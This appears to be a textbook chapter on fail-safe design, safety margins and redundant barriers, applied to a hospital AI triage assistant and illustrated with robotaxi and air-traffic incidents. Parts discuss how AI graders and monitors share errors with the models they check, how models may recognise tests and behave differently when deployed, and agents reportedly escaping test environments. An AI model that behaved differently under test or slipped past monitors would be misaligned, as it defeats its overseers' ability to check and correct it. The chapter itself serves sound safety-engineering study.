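In a train's air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, even if nobody has noticed the leak. Leveson calls this a passive safeguard, one that relies on physical principles and fails into a safe state. In a bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, magnets hold the ballast in place, so a loss of power releases it and the bathyscaphe floats up. The early Apollo missions followed a path that would have carried the spacecraft round the Moon and back to Earth if its engine had failed to put it into lunar orbit.

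The dead man's handle, another of Leveson's examples of a passive safeguard, stops a train when the driver falls asleep and lets go. It works as long as only an alert driver holds the handle down, but a driver who collapsed on top of it might also keep it pressed.

An active safeguard has to detect a problem and then respond to it. A watchdog timer, for example, counts down, and a computer must keep restarting it. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a protective action. But a computer that restarts the timer on schedule while producing wrong answers will not trigger that action. The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which Hansson describes as one of the industry's most important safety measures, is also active, because instruments have to detect the dangerous condition first.

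Engineers prefer passive safeguards because active ones must detect a hazard and respond to it, and either step can fail. A monitor should be independent of the equipment it watches, but it usually needs some of the same information, and its designers may have made the same wrong assumptions. If no passive safeguard is possible, Leveson's notes call for extremely reliable detectors. Engineers may add a device that regularly simulates the hazard to test the detector, and another that checks that these tests are still happening. Each added device can also fail, as Perrow warned of safety devices in general.

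Passive safeguards restrict the design more, and sometimes none is available. This is a particular problem for AI models. When a hose bursts, the drop in pressure can apply a brake, but a wrong ranking from the hospital's assistant looks the same as a right one and has no physical effect that could trigger a safeguard. Designers can still build passive safeguards around a model by controlling its permissions.

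### Getting to a safe state

Leveson's notes give two conditions for a protection system that moves equipment to a safe state. Such a state must exist, and the warning must come early enough to reach it. If $t_{\text{loss}}$ is the time between the start of the hazard and the loss, the second condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{loss}}.$$

A safe state can also need upkeep. A reactor that has shut down is safe only while something cools its core, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. Sometimes the least bad state is destructive, as when controllers blow up a rocket that has gone off course. The destruct mechanism can itself do serious harm if it goes off by accident.

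The notes list five types of fallback, which the hospital could adapt for its assistant.

| Fallback | What happens | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Partial shutdown | Some functions stop and the rest continue | The assistant ranks adults but not children |
| Hold | Normal service stops, but the system still acts to limit harm | The assistant ranks nobody new but keeps showing who has waited longest |
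| Emergency shutdown | Everything stops | Staff switch the assistant off |
| Manual or external control | A person or another system takes over | Nurses sort the patients |
| Restart | The system moves from the fallback back to normal | The assistant ranks patients again, with a nurse checking every ranking |

Designers have to decide in advance when to use each fallback and how the system will move between them. It should be easy to enter a safe state and hard to enter a hazardous one.

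### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. The engineering firm Exponent explained what went wrong in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with Californian regulators. The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a severe collision and pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a milder one. Just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated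 as less severe, and started to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

The taxi stopped dragging the woman because her body interfered with its wheels. One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which triggered a separate fallback for vehicle malfunctions. Without that fallback, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident.

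Companies that make self-driving cars call the result of a manoeuvre like this a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. The taxi had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer, but it moved again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian.

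Koopman thinks that a short wait for remote help would have been justified, even if it held up traffic. He also suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking roads may have influenced the design. Pulling over is often sensible, since another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. But when the software cannot tell where a person is, the car should stay where it is, because moving could do much more harm than blocking a lane on a city street.

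Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its taxis had driven a little over five million miles in total. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary, and recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person can also go wrong, as it did for Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once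 that a backlog built up.

Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported after a public hearing that someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another obstructed fire crews arriving at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

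The number of remote workers needed to keep up with requests is roughly

$$N \times r \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of cars, $r$ is how many requests each sends per hour, and $t$ is the time in hours that each request takes. Suppose that a request takes one minute. If each of the 829 cars sends one every two hours, seven people can handle them all. If a power cut raises this to four an hour, it takes 56 people, and with any fewer the backlog keeps growing until the demand falls. These rates are only an illustration. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car.

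A state that is safe for one car may be unsafe for a fleet. One car waiting at a junction for a minute is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so can paralyse a district. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the cars were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the software treats each car separately. Smith also questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could stall after an earthquake, flood or fire.

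Waymo explained that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue for checks, but it also reduces human checking when road conditions are most unusual. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars got into difficulty. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the city had sent firefighters to the substation.

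### Stopping part of a system

At 3:54 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted all departures in the United States. Routers in the air traffic control network were overloaded and sending inconsistent data, according to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026). The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) reported that more than 3,000 flights bound for American airports were in the air.

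The FAA could not tell pilots already in the air to stop, so it let them continue to their destinations and handled incoming international flights case by case, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026). The newsletter Regroup Playbook put the number that landed safely at more than 3,500 and called the process "draining" the sky. A fail-safe response was enough for parked planes, because they were already in a safe state and the FAA only had to keep them there. Planes in the air needed a fail-operational response, because their safe state was an airport that might be hours away and controllers had to keep guiding them with whatever still worked.

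By 8 p.m. the stop had led airlines to cancel 5,000 flights and delay more than 10,000, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The FAA tested its systems before letting departures resume at 8:15 p.m., but by then planes and crews were in the wrong cities, and analysts expected the recovery to take several days.

Waymo also partly shut down its service the same week. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued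 to carry passengers on city streets (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

A partial shutdown works if the fault is confined to the part that stops. Waymo's freeway withdrawal only partly meets this condition, because city streets also have roadworks and police cars. But traffic there is slower, and a car can usually stop more safely.

Leaving a safe state is a deployment decision, and a system should have to pass a check first, as it would before any other deployment. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after incidents in construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. By November its cars were driving into construction zones again. The California DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts its freeway ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo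 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Safe states for AI systems

The safe state is harder to define for a chatbot, an AI agent halfway through a task, or the hospital's assistant. Designers can make the system refuse, hand over to a person, shut down, or go back to an earlier version.

Refusal can be a safe state for a chatbot, depending on the request. Refusing to write malware leaves the user no worse off. But if a parent types that a toddler has just swallowed some tablets, a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines wastes time the child may not have. A safe refusal would at least direct the parent to emergency help. Refusal is also an active safeguard, because the model or a separate filter has to recognise the dangerous request. Otherwise, the user gets an ordinary answer. An agent can safely refuse a task before starting it, but refusing halfway through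 leaves the task half done.

If the hospital's assistant refuses to rank a patient, somebody must already have decided where that patient goes. Software that puts unranked patients at the bottom of the list would create the hazard every time the assistant refused. Railways keep unused signals at "danger", and a signaller has to clear one before a train can pass. The hospital could similarly put every new patient on a list for a nurse to see immediately, and move patients to the routine queue only after the assistant has ranked them. A refusal or a crash would then leave the patient on the nurse's list. This would not catch a confident but wrong ranking.

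It would also turn every refusal into a handover, and handover is a safe state only if the hospital has enough nurses to take over on its busiest night. Otherwise, the hospital could run into the same trouble as Waymo. Suppose 40 patients arrive each hour and the assistant passes one in twenty to a nurse, who spends five minutes on each. That takes ten minutes of a nurse's time per hour. If a network fault stops the assistant, all 40 patients need a nurse, which takes 200 minutes per hour, or more than three nurses doing nothing else.

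The person taking over also needs enough time and information. Someone who takes over an agent's task at step 37 has to find out what it did in the first 36 steps. The agent should therefore keep a readable record, and the task must be able to wait while the person reads it. Otherwise the person may respond promptly but still too late to help, as happened in the Cruise accident.

Shutting down a chatbot is simple, though it may cut off someone who is relying on it in a crisis. Shutting down an agent can do more damage. For example, an agent might move patient records to a new database by deleting each record from the old database before writing it to the new one. Shutting the agent down between those two steps would lose a record.

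Leveson's notes distinguish three kinds of stop. An emergency stop cuts the power. A production stop lets the machine finish its current task. A protection stop halts the machine at once, but may leave the power on if cutting it would cause damage. A production stop is suitable if somebody only wants to pause the agent, but not if the agent is deleting the wrong records. A protection stop could block all further deletions while a separate program restored the unfinished record. Copying and checking each record before deleting the original would be better still, because the agent could then stop at any point without losing a record.

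The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. Designers could make the agent's permission to change records expire every few minutes unless a separate monitor renews it. If the monitor crashed, the permission would lapse, much as a train's brakes engage when an air hose bursts. When the hospital's assistant is shut down, nurses have to sort all the patients, so they need regular practice doing this without it.

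Rollback is a common remedy when an update goes wrong. OpenAI used it in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. In her notes, Leveson calls this backward recovery and says it assumes that somebody can detect the error before it does damage and that the alternative will work better.

Both assumptions could be wrong in the hospital. Staff might take weeks to connect a patient's death with a wrong ranking. If the cause is a disease that has just reached the city, the old version may rank patients who have it just as badly. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed, or misread an intake form that the hospital has since redesigned. Rollback also does not undo what the new version has already done, such as the emails an agent has sent.

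Rollback is therefore most useful for faults that show up quickly and do reversible harm. The hospital should keep the entire old configuration, including its instructions and connections to other software, and check that it still works with the current forms. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. The first version has no earlier version to restore, so the only fallback is for the nurses to do the work themselves.

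### The gate as a fail-safe device

A deployment gate can break down too, for example if the test server crashes or the model that grades the answers returns blanks. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's assistant sends out each new version on the first of the month unless a test reports a problem. If the test doesn't run, it can't report a problem, so the untested version goes out.

A conservative gate is fail-safe against such a breakdown because it blocks release by default. The hospital's software would install a version only if it found a signed, recent approval for that exact version. A crashed test would produce no approval, so the old version would stay in place even if nobody noticed the crash. According to Leveson's notes, the absence of an "armed" signal should never count as proof that a weapon is unarmed. Similarly, the absence of failed tests should not count as a pass.

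The approval should also be hard to produce by accident. Nuclear weapon designers make detonation depend on a signal so complex that a fire or an electrical fault is unlikely to generate it. A release form doesn't need to be that complex, but a box ticked by default, or a script that records "pass" when the grader returns an error, could approve a release that nobody intended to approve.

The hospital can test the gate the way engineers test a sensor, by simulating the hazard. Every few months it could submit a deliberately faulty version, such as one that ranks chest pain as routine, and check that the gate rejects it. It would have to run this test away from the live system, in case the faulty version got through.

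Keeping the gate closed is safe only if the version already in use is safe. Suppose the current version ranks feverish babies too low and the update corrects this, but the tests have broken down. A closed gate would leave the babies at risk. The hospital can protect them without installing an untested update if it stops using the assistant for babies and has a nurse see each one until the tests work again.

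People are also less likely to bypass a protection system if they can quickly return to normal operation, according to Leveson's notes. If a crashed server kept the gate shut for two weeks every few months, staff would soon find a way round it. The supplier should therefore have a spare server and be able to rerun the tests within a day.

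## Safety margins and independent barriers

A fail-safe design protects against the failures its designers thought of. Engineers also make things stronger than their calculations require, and place several barriers between a hazard and a loss, to protect against failures the designers missed or underestimated.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is a ratio:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{load at which the structure fails}}{\text{greatest expected load}}$$

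If engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes and use a safety factor of 2, they design it to bear 200. The safety margin is the difference, here 100 tonnes. Sometimes a distance makes more sense than a ratio, as when air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set number of miles apart.

Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858. In the 1860s a German railway engineer, Wöhler, recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Each factor covers one way a part can fail, so a beam may need one factor against bending out of shape and another against cracking after years of use.

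Safety factors allow for five sources of failure: heavier loads than engineers foresaw, weaker materials than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

Engineers can use probabilities to describe how loads and materials vary, but they rarely have enough data on the extremes. Suppose the loads on a small bridge average 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 3. Two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit those figures equally well, and both put roughly 15 percent of loads above 13 tonnes. But about one load in 400,000 would exceed 30 tonnes under the gamma curve, compared with about one in 20,000 under the lognormal. Ordinary traffic records could not show which curve is right, and the bridge's safety might depend on the difference.

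Imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error are different because they are mistakes in the engineers' theory or in how they applied it. Engineers will not discover that their formula for a bridge is wrong by collecting more data on lorries. Hansson also doubts that a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. A safety factor of 2 gives some protection even if nobody knows what the mistake is, but only if the mistake concerns load or strength. Doubling the steel in a bridge, for example, will not save it if the river washes away its foundations.

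### The lifeboat argument

The *Titanic*'s hull was divided into 16 watertight compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those aboard. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is extremely low. According to a second analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer would keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and an error could lead to disaster.

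Some arithmetic shows how much this possibility matters. Let $p$ be the chance of sinking according to the analysis, $e$ the chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and $q$ the chance of sinking if it is. The overall chance is

$$P = (1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

Suppose the analysis gives the ship a one in a billion chance of sinking, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the chance of sinking is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the analyst's figure. The cost of the lifeboats per life saved falls from a billion dollars to about $100,000. Almost all of the danger comes from the possibility of error, so reducing the calculated chance $p$ even further would make almost no difference.

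One objection is that this reasoning sets no limit on precaution. Lifeboats can fail too, so a ship might need a second set, and then an escort vessel. By the same logic, a hospital could refuse every AI assistant forever because some test might have been wrong.

The possibility of error in a safety analysis is a stronger reason to add precautions that would still work if the analysis were wrong. Lifeboats still float if the ship sinks, but a second set would mostly fail in the same storms as the first. Each further precaution also has less harm left to prevent. If the first set of lifeboats would save nine people in ten, a second set would cost the same but could save at most the remaining one.

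This gives only a rough stopping point, because it depends on a guess about how often such analyses are wrong. One sensible engineer might guess one in 100, and another might guess one in 10,000. Hansson concludes that calculations can support an engineer's judgement but never replace it.

At the hospital, the nurse who rechecks the routine queue serves the same purpose as a lifeboat on a ship. Excellent test results for a new version of the assistant would not be a good reason to remove her, because she is most useful when those results are misleading.

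### Margins for AI capabilities

Engineers can compare a bridge's load with its strength because they measure both in tonnes, but AI capabilities have no agreed unit. A model that scores 80 percent on a test is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40 percent, and nobody knows how to define half of a dangerous capability.

Developers can act before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Suppose biologists judge that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen once it solves 60 percent of a set of laboratory problems. The developer might then require its strongest safeguards at 40 percent.

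The gap allows for abilities that a model has but does not show in tests. A small team with a few weeks will not find every useful prompt or connect the model to every useful tool. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's safety rules, warns that no team, however skilled, can elicit as much from a model as internet users will after release, and that developers should allow for this when they set their thresholds.

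Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Developers choose the size of the margin. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, similarly uses early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is nearing a dangerous capability.

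The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined its safety margin in terms of effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also counts improvements in training methods. The company planned to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set the warning level a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the warning level at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next.

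This resembles an engineer's safety factor, but it has a weaker basis. Steel makers have broken many beams to learn how strong they are. Nobody has a comparable record of models becoming dangerous, so the level treated as dangerous is itself a judgement. A new tool can also make a deployed model more capable without increasing its effective compute.

The hospital is better off because it can measure how often the assistant misses an emergency. If it will tolerate one miss in 1,000 urgent patients, it could require at most one in 2,000 during testing, a safety factor of 2. That would cover some of the difference between stored cases and real patients, but not a disease the assistant has never seen.

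### The arithmetic of barriers

A barrier is a measure that prevents a hazard from becoming a loss or limits the damage. Suppose the hospital has three barriers to keep an urgent patient from waiting unseen in the routine queue. A second AI model reviews each ranking, a nurse rechecks the queue, and a monitor sounds an alarm if a patient's pulse or blood pressure becomes dangerous. Each barrier fails once in every 100 times it is needed.

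If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one barrier makes the failure of another no more likely, the hospital can multiply the probabilities:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut on a crowded night. With $n$ barriers, a failure rate of $p$ each, and a shared fraction $\beta$, the chance that they all fail is

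$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n.$$

The first term is $0.1 \times 0.01$, or one in 1,000, and the second is less than one in a million.

| Number of barriers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth barrier that shares the same weakness would add almost no protection. The hospital would gain far more by giving the monitor its own battery. If that and similar changes cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, the chance that all three barriers fail would drop to about one in 10,000.

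Engineers call this kind of shared breakdown a common-cause failure. Leveson distinguishes it from a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way but possibly for different reasons.

On 24 June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and airlines considered the loss of all four so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument error. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) explains that volcanic ash had clogged every engine. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud.

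Maintenance can also cause physically separate parts to fail together. The engines of a Lockheed L-1011 did so because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

Downer argues that regulators rely on redundancy, or backups, partly because it lets them multiply failure probabilities. The American rule is that a safety-critical part of an airliner may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test that long. But if a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the calculated chance that two independent ones both fail is one in 100 million. The calculation depends on how independent the parts are, and to measure that, engineers would have to run the tests they were trying to avoid. According to Downer,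 regulators get more of their confidence in new aircraft from their close resemblance to older ones that have flown safely for years.

### Programs written separately

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, in June 1996, after its guidance computer generated a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical and had shut down for the same reason. An obvious remedy is to make the backup different. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

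*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, each working alone, wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

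Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But people who work separately can still make mistakes in the same places. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed together. The students also gave strikingly similar lists of the parts of the problem they had found hardest.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment did have limits, since most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience and all of them solved the same problem. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could show that versions fail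 independently at the reliability levels life-critical systems require, so engineers should not simply assume that they do.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 test cases. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

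Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made this mistake.

Voting still reduced failures because it removed errors unique to one program, though it left errors that several shared. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times.

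Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs written by twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote gave less than 30 percent of the improvement expected from independent programs.

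Different versions of a program are more useful when a disagreement between them can trigger a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. Neither program has to be right every time, as long as both do not make the same mistake at once.

### When more barriers make things worse

Downer gives an example in which two engines are safer than four. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Each engine therefore has a 0.01 chance of exploding and a 0.09 chance of merely stopping. With $n$ engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

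$$1 - 0.99^n + 0.09^n,$$

which is 2.8 percent for two engines and 3.9 percent for four. The extra engines almost remove the danger of losing all power, but they also bring more chances of an explosion. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing has used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two.

Redundancy brings further problems when the barriers are people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could reduce security for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, since each new guard is also one more person who might help an attacker. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. On the *Titanic*,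 for example, confidence in the ship's watertight compartments led to the shortage of lifeboats.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force as it grew, and the results supported two of the three ideas. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn) accepts that such effects occur, but points out that they only show the need to think carefully about how many guards to use. More guards may still bring a large benefit.

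Bunn's conclusion seems right for the hospital too. If nurses know that a second model reviews each ranking, they may check the routine queue less carefully. The review could still be worthwhile, but the hospital should measure how many emergencies staff miss with and without it rather than assume that it helps.

### Robinson's call for nuclear-style layers

In October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. That summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. Robinson argued that AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with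 "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

In a radio interview that month, Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough backups to stop that mistake from causing a crash, and Robinson wants governments to expect the same of AI companies (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Top AI executives had agreed in September to internal controls and outside analysts, but only as self-regulation.

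Layered safeguards are good at stopping a tired mechanic's mistake, because the next person to check the aircraft is probably not tired too. They are much worse at stopping a problem that affects every layer, such as Robinson's main complaint, a company culture that moves too fast. A rushed company will probably rush its testing, its monitoring and its reviews. It would therefore gain little from another internal review, and more from a reviewer who does not work to the company's launch dates.

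Robinson also warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in real use. This would be a common cause of failure across a whole set of tests. A developer might get good results on 20 different evaluations only because the model recognised each one as a test. A margin on the scores would not help much either, because a margin assumes that the error has a limited size.

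The comparison with nuclear safety is most useful where the layers are physically different. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Copper, clay and rock are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Often, several of the barriers around an AI model are other AI models that filter its answers, watch its actions or grade its tests. These may have been trained on much the same text as the model they check, so they may fail for the same reasons.

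### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

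Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

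$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one.

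Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People disagree about some of these sentences, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested one common training method on smaller models, and it did not produce the effect.

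### One model checking another

The effective number of judges describes how much a panel's average tells us. For a barrier, the more useful figure is how often the second model misses what the first has missed. If two models each have an error rate of $p$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two models each have an error rate of 8 percent and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both are wrong in nearly 5 percent of cases. So when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.6 percent of cases.

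A weaker model can be a better check. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open models. These were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. By similar arithmetic, one of these small models would miss about 45 percent of a leading model's errors. It would also flag about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, and someone would have to deal with those false alarms.

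Shared errors are a particular problem for a deployment gate that uses one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, and in some cases especially those from their own company. If the hospital's assistant and its grader share the error that a heart attack always causes chest pain, the gate will approve the assistant even though it can miss heart attacks that don't.

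The hospital should therefore measure how often the assistant and its checker miss the same emergency, rather than multiply their error rates. It could collect a few hundred past cases in which doctors later established how urgent the patient was, run both models on them, and count the emergencies both missed. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of this kind for finding shared mistakes.

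It could also choose a check that uses different information. Downer calls this functional diversity and gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. The assistant and a second language model both read the nurse's notes, so both will miss a symptom that the nurse left out. The monitor that measures the patient's pulse and blood pressure does not depend on the notes. A nurse who looks at the patient before seeing the assistant's ranking is also more independent than one who looks afterwards. Neither check is perfectly independent, because both may miss a patient with normal blood pressure and no obvious distress.

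### One version for every user

A supplier usually gives all its customers the same version of an AI assistant, so any fault in it reaches all of them. If a nurse wrongly believes that young people do not have strokes, the mistake affects only the patients she sees, whereas an assistant that has learned the same thing will make the mistake in all the hospitals using it at once.

Using the same assistant at several hospitals also removes a barrier that nobody designed. A patient sent home from one hospital can go to another, where a different nurse may notice what the first one missed. If both use the same assistant, the patient may get the same wrong ranking twice.

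Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a hiring simulation where each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews ($0.75^{20}$). When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and employers with good judgment would also agree to reject them. But the models also shared errors, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one model was more likely to be wrongly rejected by others.

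A single version does have advantages. Hospitals that use it can pool their records, so they may notice a fault too rare for any one hospital to recognise. The supplier can then correct it everywhere at once, but a faulty correction would spread just as quickly. Keeping a few hospitals on the previous version for a while could limit the damage from a bad update and give the others results to compare with their own.

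## What testing and staged release can show

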